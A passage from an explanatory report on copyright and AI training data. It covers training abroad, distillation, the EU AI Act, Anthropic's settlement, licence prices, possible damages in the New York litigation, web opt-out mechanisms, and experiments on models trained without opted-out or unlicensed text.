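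The plan works only if the company moves all of the copying. Preparing a dataset also makes copies, so a company that prepared its dataset in California and trained in Tokyo would still have infringed in California. The company would also need American courts to agree with the English judge that weights are not copies of the training works. Otherwise, bringing the model into the United States could also be an infringement. Moving would not affect claims over earlier models.

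A large company could probably run a Japanese subsidiary and rent enough chips there. A start-up with ten employees would find this much harder, so the chance to train abroad may give the richest developers another advantage over smaller rivals.

### Distilling a model trained elsewhere

A company can also benefit from foreign training without training abroad itself. In a method called distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones.

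Training one model on another's outputs can take little data. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000.

Distillation weakens a national limit on training data because the company doing it trains on text generated by a stronger model and never copies the original books. A novel's copyright owner could complain only if that text repeated protected passages. The stronger model's developer may forbid distillation in its terms of service, but those terms give the copyright owner no rights.

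Distillation adds to the Justice Department's worry about uneven burdens. If American developers had to buy licences, a foreign rival could query their models and cheaply gain some of the benefit of the licensed works. But the rival would save on computing and research in the same way, so a fair use ruling would remove only part of its advantage. Distillation can't replace original training everywhere, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. That model's owner can also cut off customers who seem to be copying it.

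### How far the EU tries to reach

The European Union has tried to stop developers from avoiding its rules by training elsewhere. According to Kochetkov, the AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of its training data, wherever it trained the model. Companies have until August 2027 to publish the summary for models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025.

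Suppose a company trains a model in Japan on articles from a French newspaper that has opted out. The copying may be lawful in Japan, and French copyright law does not apply to it. But if the company sells the model in Paris without a policy for respecting opt-outs, it breaches the AI Act. The European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. If the company's revenue were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also tell the company to withdraw the model from the market.

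The Act is a less certain remedy for the newspaper than a copyright claim. The Commission decides whether to enforce it, and any fine goes to public funds. The developer could also challenge the rule's reach. The statement that the duty applies wherever the training took place is in the Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the law but which doesn't create duties by itself. The developer might argue that the EU can't apply a European opt-out to copying done in Japan.

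Leaving Europe would mean giving up a very large market, and running a separate model for European customers would be expensive, so a developer might find it easier to respect European opt-outs everywhere. If many did, EU law would affect training in California more than British law affects training by companies based in London.

### Has copyright moved a frontier training run?

There is no clear public case of a developer moving frontier model training abroad because of copyright. Hwang and Levine warned that China would benefit if AI companies left, but they named no company that had done so. They also expected copyright penalties to bankrupt many developers, though Anthropic has since paid its copyright settlement and continued training models.

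Stability AI comes closest to an example of national limits shifting training abroad. The company was based in London, where the law requires permission for commercial training, and it said it had done all its training abroad. But a British company had other good reasons to train abroad, such as the large data centres in the United States. The trade body techUK argued that the British government's decision in March 2026 would push training to America. The government admitted that month that it had little reliable evidence on how copyright affects British AI development.

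The lack of examples of developers moving training abroad is only weak evidence that they would stay under stricter rules. No American court has yet required a frontier developer to license all its training data, so no developer has had a strong reason to leave. Developers may also not disclose why they chose a location.

The United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputers in mid-2025, by Hwang and Levine's figure. For developers to move half of that capacity abroad, other countries would together need two and a half times the capacity they had. A single training run needs much less, so one company could train one model abroad. But a whole industry could not move to Japan for its copyright law without spending years building data centres and finding power for them.

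Japan has had one of the most permissive copyright laws in the world since 2018, yet the leading developers are in the United States and China. Those countries have more chips, more money to buy them, and more researchers who have trained very large models. Permissive copyright may help a country that already has these things, but it has not made up for Japan's lack of them.

Data could become more important as other limits ease. Hwang and Levine cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Private archives and new writing could set models apart once every developer has the open web, and the cost of buying that material would then matter more to a company that had to pay it. At present, though, copyright seems more likely to affect which books a developer uses and how it gets them than which country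 it trains in.

### How rights holders answer the security argument

Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the music industry and other copyright owners take the opposite view of the law, that AI companies need permission before they train on protected works. If that view is right, a foreign rival ignoring the law is a poor reason for an American company to do the same, just as patent copying by some factories abroad is a poor reason for American factories to stop paying for patents.

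Owners can also cite Judge Chhabria's view that developers would find a way to pay for books they needed. His view counters the claim that licensing would halt American AI, but doesn't address Sag's objection that individual licences can't cover the open web. A collective or compulsory licence might cover it, but would still add a cost that Chinese developers could avoid.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee rejected the economic side of the argument in March 2026. It said that weakening copyright to attract AI companies would be a very poor bet, because the creative industries contributed £124 billion to the economy in 2023 and the AI sector only £12 billion in 2024. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because the AI sector could grow much faster and a new exception would cost the creative industries only part of their income. But the committee was right that a government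 should count losses on both sides.

American copyright owners can also point to a law that the Justice Department mentions only in a footnote. When a company copies a protected work for the federal government and with its consent, the owner can't stop the copying but can claim compensation from the government. The Department does not contend that the government authorised any of the copying in the OpenAI case. If the government needed a model trained on particular books for national security, it could authorise the copying and pay the owners. That would suit a model built for the military better than a chatbot sold to the public, and taxpayers would pay for it.

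## What settlements and licences cost beside a frontier model

Whether paying for data would keep new companies out of frontier AI depends on how much the data costs and how much money those companies have. Anthropic's settlement with authors is the best documented payment, because a judge had to examine its terms in public. Most licences are private contracts whose prices become known only when somebody tells a reporter or a listed company discloses them to investors.

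### The $1.5 billion settlement

Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in northern California, approved Anthropic's settlement in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic is paying about $3,109 for each of the 482,460 books covered, roughly four times the $750 minimum for statutory damages.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, so the settlement paid nothing for most of them. A book qualified only if it had a standard retail number, such as an ISBN, and its owner had registered the US copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The settlement comes to about $214 a copy if spread over all seven million, some of which were presumably duplicates.

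The authors' lawyers receive roughly $101.5 million of the fund, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Copyright owners who filed claims share what is left after other costs. By April 2026, claims covered 91.3 percent of the listed books. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported that first payments of about $2,203.56 a book, some 70 percent of each award, would go out in late November. That implies a full award of about $3,150 a book, which many authors will have to split with a publisher.

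The settlement also let Anthropic pay in instalments. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026) gives the schedule as $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million in each of September 2026 and September 2027. According to Entangled Text, the company's public offering in November 2026 then made the last instalment due within 30 days. Anthropic therefore had to pay it about nine months early, but had just raised far more than it owed.

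Anthropic's payment bought very little permission. The authors' release covers claims only up to August 25, 2025, and excludes claims over its models' output. Associated Press (2026) described the payment as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude, but Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If so, $3,000 is a poor guide to a book's value for training. It reflects the risk of statutory damages, which don't depend on how much a book improves a model.

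A few owners thought they could get more money, so they opted out of the settlement for 1,802 books and can still sue. Those books would cost Anthropic $1.35 million at the lowest ordinary award and $270 million at the highest award.

### Published prices for other works

Anthropic's settlement is the largest publicly known sum to come from a copyright claim against an AI company, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Licences with known prices cost much less.

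| Payer and owner | Price | Status | What the payment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, authors and publishers | $1.5 billion in total | Confirmed | Past copying only |
| OpenAI, News Corp | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits | Reported | Articles in answers, and improving OpenAI's products |
| Amazon, The New York Times | $20 million to $25 million a year | Reported | Training and live use |
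| Microsoft, HarperCollins | $5,000 a book for three years | Deal confirmed, price reported | Training |
| An unnamed technology company, Wiley | $23 million | Confirmed | Training on academic and professional books |
| Several developers, Shutterstock | $104 million in 2023 | Confirmed | Training on images and other media |
| Google and others, Reddit | $203 million over two to three years | Total confirmed | Live access and training |
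| Suno and Udio, Warner Music | Not published | Deals confirmed | Past claims and new licensed music services |

The Wall Street Journal reported the News Corp and New York Times prices. Reddit disclosed its total in its 2024 IPO prospectus. HarperCollins confirmed a deal, and one of its authors made the offer public, which was $2,500 each for him and the publisher.

Sag has pointed out that several of these prices cover more than permission to train. A licensing specialist who writes as posth doubts that most of the reported agreements are licences, because a proper licence would need the original creators' consent. If that is right, the table overstates what developers now pay for training rights alone.

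Copyright owners would probably charge more if courts required permission. At present a developer can often scrape an article instead, which costs so little that publishers can't ask for much. In Digiday's *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces*, the privacy lawyer Alan Chapell says that "the black market is the marketplace", and TollBit, a content marketplace, counts around 40 services that scrape pages for AI companies.

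The New York Times's licence with Amazon shows how low current prices are. PPC Land reports, citing the newspaper's chief executive, that it spends close to $2 billion a year producing about half a million works, or about $4,000 each. Amazon's reported fee comes to at most $50 for each new work, even if none of the fee is for the archive. A newspaper could accept that as extra income, but it wouldn't cover the cost of producing the work.

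### Beside a training run and a funding round

Computing is usually the largest cost of building a frontier model. Suppose a company trains one with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and roughly the scale of a recent frontier run. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but a training run might use only 40 percent of that. The company would need about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

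That sum excludes salaries, failed runs and preliminary experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that less than half of that went to final training runs. Anthropic's settlement would pay for ten of the runs in the example, but less than four months of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

The $1.5 billion settlement was a serious expense for Anthropic when the company agreed to it, even though it was growing quickly. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion, and its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. The settlement equalled 12 percent of that funding round and about 30 percent of a year's revenue. By the time of its public offering, Anthropic was much larger and could easily afford the settlement, which equalled 1.8 percent of the $81.3 billion the offering raised.

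The same settlement would be harder for a start-up to pay. Stability AI raised $101 million in 2022, soon after it released Stable Diffusion. A $1.5 billion settlement would have been about 15 times that amount, and the first instalment alone about three times. Mistral, a French developer and one of Europe's best funded AI companies, raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025. That round would have covered the settlement, but left only about a quarter of the money for chips and staff.

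A start-up that pirated the same books as Anthropic would face the same bill, because statutory damages depend on the number of works. It could avoid that bill by getting its books lawfully.

### What 10.8 million articles could cost

At the minimum award of $750 per work, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe $8.1 billion for the 10.8 million works in the New York litigation. At the $150,000 maximum, they would owe $1.62 trillion. There are good reasons to expect a much smaller award than these totals, which lawyers and journalists often quote.

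The 10.8 million figure counts the works the publishers say they own, not the works OpenAI copied. PPC Land traces it to OpenAI's brief, which adds up the claims of five news plaintiffs. The Times accounts for 6,030,928 of the works. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million in its training data. But the count excludes the books in the authors' lawsuits, which would add to OpenAI's potential liability.

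The publishers also want an award for each article, but OpenAI disputes that each article counts as a separate work. US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages, so a judge might allow only one award for each issue of a newspaper. The Times articles in the case date from 1928 to 2024, a period of about 35,400 issues if the paper published one a day.

| What the court counts | Number | At $750 | At $150,000 |
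|---|---|---|---|
| All works the publishers assert | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| Works their experts found in training data | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $945 billion |
| Times articles | 6.03 million | $4.5 billion | $905 billion |
| Times issues | About 35,400 | $27 million | $5.3 billion |

Counting by issue would cut the Times's damages by a factor of about 170. Stein might well choose something in between. The appeals court above him has treated a music album as one work but allowed separate awards for songs the record company also sold individually. By analogy, an article on the Times's website might earn its own award, while one that appeared only in print would not. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that two-thirds of the Times works appeared before 1981, when the newspaper had no website. If Stein counted those by issue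 and the rest by article, the minimum for the Times would be about $1.5 billion, close to the amount Anthropic agreed to pay.

Gaps in registration could reduce the number again. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Until 2024, Nieman Lab reported, the Copyright Office made news websites file and pay for each article page separately, and many never registered their articles. The Office then let them register in bulk, but too late for most claims over ChatGPT's training.

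The highest award is also unlikely, because it requires proof of wilful infringement and OpenAI can argue that it reasonably believed training was fair use. Martínez-Olguín also noted when she approved Anthropic's settlement that enormous statutory damages for a large class could violate due process, as several courts have warned. The news publishers are not suing as a class, but OpenAI could make a similar objection to an award in the hundreds of billions.

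If Stein rules that training was fair use, the publishers get nothing for it. Some of their works have little copyright protection anyway, such as the sports results from July 1941 and the list of Colorado snowfall totals that OpenAI's lawyers mention.

Most of these arguments come from OpenAI, which has an interest in making the number look small, and the court has not accepted them. But even the plaintiffs don't claim trillions. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) claims "billions of dollars" in statutory and actual damages. OpenAI could probably survive a bill of that size, but a start-up could not.

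### Three lawful ways to get a book

A developer that wants books without a lawsuit can use old ones, buy and scan newer ones, or pay for a licence. These options differ greatly in price.

Books published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. Harvard's library released about 983,000 such volumes as a dataset in 2025. A developer pays only to download, clean and store the text, which should come to well under a dollar a book. But the dataset holds about 242 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, and it includes almost nothing on modern science or computing. Lemley and Noti-Victor call it impractical to train a text model only on old works and the few modern ones that are free. They point out that Common Corpus, a large dataset of free and openly licensed text, doesn't work well in every field.

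Buying and scanning a book costs more, but still surprisingly little. Google spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, or roughly $5 to $25 each. It borrowed the books from libraries, so it didn't have to buy them but did have to return them undamaged. Anthropic bought second-hand copies, which it could cut apart to scan faster. Judge Alsup recorded that Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, which also suggests dollars or tens of dollars each.

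If a second-hand copy costs $10 with delivery, and cutting, scanning and converting it to text costs another $5, Anthropic could have bought and scanned all 482,460 books in the settlement for about $7.2 million. It is paying roughly 200 times that for having pirated them. Even seven million copies would have cost only $105 million at the same price, if the company could have found them all for sale.

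The best public figure for the price of a licence is Microsoft's $5,000 a book for three years. At that price, licensing half a million books would cost $2.5 billion.

| Route | Cost per book | Cost of 500,000 books | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free works | Under $1 | Under $500,000 | Almost no modern books |
| Buying and scanning | About $15 | $7.5 million | Depends on training being fair use |
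| Licence | About $5,000 | $2.5 billion | Owners can refuse, and the licence ends |

A licence offers benefits that a scan doesn't, such as a clean digital file and protection from a lawsuit. While American judges accept scanning, few developers would pay $4,985 a book for those benefits on ordinary titles unless they expected the law to change. Microsoft chose particular nonfiction titles, so its price may be higher than an average book would fetch.

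Developers cannot always avoid licences by buying and scanning books. Alsup's approval of the practice does not bind other judges. One author asked Martínez-Olguín to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, and she replied that the request went beyond the settlement. Developers also cannot buy second-hand copies of a private news archive or a forum's deleted posts. In Britain, commercial training needs permission, so owning the paper book would not be enough.

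### Where the price becomes a barrier

Suppose a developer budgets a tenth of its funds for half a million books. With Stability AI's $101 million, it could pay up to about $20 a book. With Mistral's $2 billion, it could pay up to $400, and with the proceeds of Anthropic's public offering, about $16,000.

All three companies could therefore afford to buy and scan books. Only the one with Anthropic's money could pay Microsoft's price to license half a million books, which would cost more than Mistral's entire funding round. The one-tenth share is arbitrary, but doubling it would not change who can pay. Licensing fewer books would, because a company like Mistral could pay $250 million for 50,000 carefully chosen titles, though one like Stability AI still could not.

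Books are also a small part of the training data, so the developer would still need text from the web. Half a million books at about 130,000 tokens each contain 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the tokens Llama 3 was trained on.

News publishers charge annual licence fees, which suit a company with steady revenue. Ten licences at the top of the range reported for Amazon's deal with the Times would cost $250 million a year. That is about 2 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. A company like Mistral would spend an eighth of its $2 billion funding round on them each year, and one like Stability AI would run out of money in five months.

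Under the American rulings so far, data costs too little to keep out a start-up that can afford the computing for a frontier model. Scanning half a million books costs about 5 percent as much as a $140 million training run. The price becomes a barrier at tens of dollars a book for a company with $100 million and at hundreds for one with $2 billion. If courts required developers to license books and owners charged thousands of dollars for each, the largest companies could keep training on books, while nearly all their potential rivals would have to do without most of them. The theory that licences benefit incumbents predicts this outcome, but it would require a change in the law.

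## How opt-outs work and what models lose by them

A developer that doesn't buy licences can still copy most of the open web unless copyright owners object. Many now object with an opt-out, a notice that a work may not be used for training. In the United States such a notice has no settled legal effect, because fair use doesn't depend on the owner's consent. In the European Union, copying that would otherwise be lawful can be infringement if the owner has opted out.

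### The European rule, step by step

The EU's 2019 copyright directive and its AI Act fit together as follows:

1. The developer needs lawful access to the work. A page that anyone can open normally qualifies.
2. Article 4 of the directive then lets the developer copy the work for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns. The developer may keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires.
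3. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For works published online, the owner should use "machine-readable means".
4. A developer who wants a reserved work needs a licence, unless another exception applies. Article 3 gives research organisations an exception of their own, which owners can't opt out of.
5. Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

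If courts decide that the mining exception doesn't cover training generative models, a developer will need permission whether or not the owner has posted a notice.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the fifth step. According to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), companies that sign it promise to obey robots.txt and other technical restrictions. A signatory that also runs a search engine must let a site refuse training and still appear in search results. The researchers object that the EU's AI Office has to trust each developer's description of its filtering, and investigates only after somebody reports a problem. They also wrongly treat the code as binding on every foreign company that sells in Europe. The Act binds those companies, but they can comply with it without signing the code.

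### What counts as a readable notice

The directive doesn't define "machine-readable". Its preamble mentions a website's terms and conditions, but those are written for people. Kochetkov reports that the European Commission consulted from December 2025 to January 2026 on which technical formats should count.

German courts faced the same question in a case about a single photograph. In 2021 LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B image dataset, downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website and used software to check whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, barred automated programs from downloading its content, and Kneschke sued.

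The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It applied the research exception, so the agency's terms made no difference. But the judges added that a notice in ordinary language might well be machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand such notices. That reading would let owners reserve their rights with a sentence in their terms.

The appeal court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but took a stricter view of notices. It held that software must be able to detect a reservation and act on it automatically, and that Kneschke had not shown that software could do this with ordinary sentences in 2021. The court left open whether such a sentence would be enough to prevent copying done with today's technology, and it allowed a further appeal.

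Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined the terms pages of websites in five EU countries and estimated that fewer than one site in a thousand used them to refuse data mining or AI training. Counting these refusals as opt-outs would raise the total in Germany by only about 5 percent.

### Notices, blocks and tolls

Nearly all opt-outs use robots.txt, a file that search engines have relied on since the 1990s. Each entry names a crawler and lists the pages the site owner asks it not to visit. An owner refuses OpenAI's training crawler by writing `User-agent: GPTBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /`. The owner has to know each crawler's name and add new ones as companies launch them.

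Newer formats describe the use instead of naming the crawler. In 2025, Cloudflare introduced the robots.txt line `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`. Another format, the TDM Reservation Protocol, was designed for the European rule, but Lawenda found that it was the main signal in less than 2 percent of opt-outs in every country he studied.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched by a group of publishers and technology companies in September 2025, lets owners set licensing terms, including a price. A line in robots.txt points the crawler to a second file that contains these terms in machine-readable form. The owner might allow training for free with credit, or charge per page or per answer.

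All of these are only notices, and a crawler can ignore them. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a rival system of consent and payment, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Robots.txt also works badly for bots that collect pages for several uses at once. These bots make more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classifies, and a site that blocks one to keep its pages out of training data may also drop out of search results.

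A network-level block actually stops the crawler. Cloudflare's servers sit between a website and its visitors, and can refuse a connection based on the visitor's declared name, internet address or behaviour. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) says the company has blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025. Lawenda describes the change more narrowly, saying that Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether they want the block.

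Pay-per-crawl lets publishers charge crawlers instead of blocking them. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server responds with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, it receives the page and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. The crawler must also verify its identity with a cryptographic signature, because otherwise anyone could run up charges in another company's name.

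### Copies on other sites

An opt-out notice covers only one website, but a popular article is soon copied to many others. A newspaper can refuse every AI crawler and still find its reporting in a training dataset because a blogger pasted the text into a site that doesn't block crawlers in its robots.txt file.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much text survives this way. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. Then they searched what was left for strings of 50 consecutive words or word-pieces that also appeared on the refusing sites. Before filtering, 0.354 percent of documents matched something from The New York Times. Afterwards 0.267 percent did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained.

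Some matches are harmless. One passage that matched Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which has long been out of copyright. But Fan and colleagues found that many of the remaining Times matches came from republished articles. An owner could deal with those only by finding each copy and getting it taken down, or by persuading developers to compare texts as well as web addresses.

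Many developers also take pages from Common Crawl's archive without visiting the original site, so a notice that names only OpenAI's GPTBot doesn't keep a page away from them, or even from OpenAI if it uses the archive. Lawenda found that, among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, only 18 percent in Hungary and 53 percent in Poland also refuse Common Crawl's crawler.

### How many sites refuse

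The first large audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), found that in April 2023 almost no sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. A year later, such restrictions covered more than 5 percent of the text in three widely used training datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Later counts vary widely with the kind of site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most popular websites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) compares reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites, most of them small, in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

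| Sites | When | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most popular | Mid-2025 | 25.2% refuse GPTBot |
| The million most popular | Mid-2025 | 10.6% refuse GPTBot, 9.1% Anthropic's ClaudeBot |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | 2025 | 60.0% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | 2025 | 9.1% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Sites in five EU countries | October 2026 | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) opt out |

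Most of the web has not opted out, but the most useful sites opt out far more often than the rest. If developers obeyed every opt-out, their datasets would lose a larger share of professional news than of fabricated news.

The figures for small sites are also a poor measure of what their owners want. Lawenda traced 78 percent of Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of Slovak ones to companies that write the notice into their customers' files by default, mainly Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Between 60 and 95 percent of a company's customer sites had an opt-out when the company turned it on for everyone, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners had to turn it on themselves.

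This could cause legal trouble, because Article 4(3) refers to a reservation by the rights holder. A developer might argue that a shop owner who never saw the setting has not reserved any rights. It is also unsafe to infer from a missing notice that a site's owner has no objection, since the owner may never have heard of robots.txt. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which creators strongly wanted control over crawlers but seldom used the stronger network-level blocks.

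Counts based on robots.txt also miss sites that block crawlers without listing the block in that file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 486 reputable news sites that actively blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers. Fewer than half of those sites also disallowed both crawlers in robots.txt.

### How often crawlers obey

There is less evidence about whether crawlers obey robots.txt files than about what the files contain, because anyone can read a site's file but only the site's operator can see which crawlers ignored it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* summarises 2025 research by Kim and colleagues, which found that crawlers obeyed strict instructions less than mild ones. For example, a crawler might slow down when asked but keep collecting pages after a site told it to stop entirely.

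The marketplace TollBit reported that about 13 percent of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 percent at the end of 2024. The company sells tools for blocking and charging bots, so it gains when publishers distrust robots.txt. Its figures also combine crawlers that gather training data with bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question. Some companies argue that the second kind acts for a person and needn't obey rules written for crawlers.

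A bot that gives a false name makes any such figure too low. If it claims to be an ordinary browser, the operator may count it as a human reader.

### Is it unlawful to get past a block?

Copyright owners have begun to argue that evading a technical barrier is illegal in itself, even if the training is fair use. US law forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each page separately, a developer that got past a block on ten million pages would owe at least $2 billion.

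These claims depend on the type of barrier. Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology news, argued in the New York litigation that OpenAI had broken this law by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in late 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to the lawn. A paywall, a login or a network-level block comes much closer to controlling access. Publishers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to replace notices with blocks.

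On October 6, 2026, Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in an Ontario court, according to *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (Karadeglija, 2026). The report was distributed by The Canadian Press, one of the plaintiffs. The publishers allege that Anthropic copied their articles to develop Claude, broke their websites' terms of service and got around their measures to restrict copying. They also allege that it still scrapes their sites in response to users' prompts. No court has tested the allegations, and Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when the report appeared.

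The circumvention claim will be easier to prove if the publishers used paywalls or blocks and not only robots.txt. If it succeeds, a developer could win the argument over training and still have to pay for how it got the articles, much as Anthropic did over pirated books.

Bots can also disguise themselves. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that a retailer had won against an AI shopping agent, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*. The developer had chosen not to identify the software as an AI agent. The case concerned purchases inside customers' own accounts, so it has little bearing on crawlers that collect training data.

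### What a small model loses when its developer obeys

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test of what models lose through opt-outs. They removed sites holding 8 percent of the text in FineWeb-Edu, then trained two models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. The models differed only in whether that text came from the full collection or the filtered one.

Across ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without opted-out text averaged 42.8 percent, and the model trained with it averaged 42.5 percent. Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This cut about another 4 percent of the text, and the average was 42.6 percent. They think the score barely changed because other sites repeat most of what newspapers report.

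The compliant model's tiny lead on average comes from one test, WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two options a pronoun refers to. The compliant model scored 57.5 percent and the other 52.2 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without WinoGrande, the compliant model averages 41.1 percent and the other 41.4 percent. Both differences in the averages are probably noise.

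Medicine was the main exception. Nine medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, accounted for about 10 billion of the removed tokens, ten times as many as the ten largest news sites. The researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text, then trained it on another 100 billion with or without the medical pages. Including those pages raised its score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. In a shorter run, the biomedical research score fell slightly and the health and science score rose by less than a point.

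The medical result suggests that a developer could obey opt-outs cheaply by doing most of its training on permitted text and buying licences for a few specialised sites to use near the end of training. It would have to negotiate with nine medical publishers rather than a million website owners.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Peukert's formula, which implies that losing 8 percent of works would cut the value of AI by about 21 percent. He was estimating what users would pay, not test scores, and a model can lose something users value without scoring lower on tests. But the experiment showed no sign of a loss that large.

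### Training only on works that are free to use

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It includes only works that are in the public domain or carry a licence letting anyone reuse them for any purpose, and it leaves out all others even if their owners have not opted out.

Their dataset draws on 30 sources, including research papers, patents, computer code, court decisions and Wikipedia. They rejected some large collections entirely because of the risk of "license laundering", in which someone reposts a protected work under a free licence without the right to do so. They also checked by hand the thousand websites that contributed the most text, because a free licence on a web page may cover only one of its pictures.

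They then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 percent on eleven tests, compared with 53.4 percent for Meta's first Llama model of the same size, which was also trained on a trillion tokens. A version of Comma trained on two trillion tokens averaged 57.4 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for Llama 2 and 58.8 percent for a model from DeepSeek.

The averages don't show that Comma did better than Llama at programming but worse at predicting everyday events. Comma solved 36.5 percent of the problems in a programming test, compared with Llama's 19.9 percent. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an everyday scene is likely to continue, Comma scored 62.6 percent and Llama 76.2. A likely reason is that people write about hobbies, sports and household chores on personal blogs, and very few blogs carry a free licence.

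The comparison with Llama also makes the data look a little better than it is, because Comma came two years later and its makers could use better training methods. Kandpal and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models that differed only in their data. The model trained on free works averaged 40.8 percent, while one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7 percent.

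Quantity is a bigger obstacle. After cleaning, the dataset holds roughly 460 billion tokens, and patents make up more than a third of it by size. Kandpal and colleagues reached two trillion only by repeating some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3, a model of similar size that averaged 71.3 percent, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Matching that would have taken nearly 80 passes through the whole collection, and a model learns less from each repetition.

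### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments. Researchers, mainly at Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built two models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights and trained both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

Most dataset builders follow a site's robots.txt file only as it stood on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team collected the files of up to two million of the largest sites in January 2025 and applied them to pages crawled as far back as 2013. If a site's 2025 file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's pages from earlier crawls. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the non-English text. The team kept pages from sites that had gone offline or had no robots.txt file.

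They also changed the training to discourage memorisation, skipping about 2 percent of the tokens when correcting the model so that it never learned any passage as an unbroken sequence. Even when a passage appeared 128 times in the data, the model did not reproduce it word for word.

The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 percent on a set of tests of general language understanding, and Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size averaged 67.3 percent. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, Apertus scored 65.2 percent and Llama scored 75.9 percent. The smaller versions were much closer on MMLU, with Apertus at 61.6 percent and Llama at 63.4 percent.

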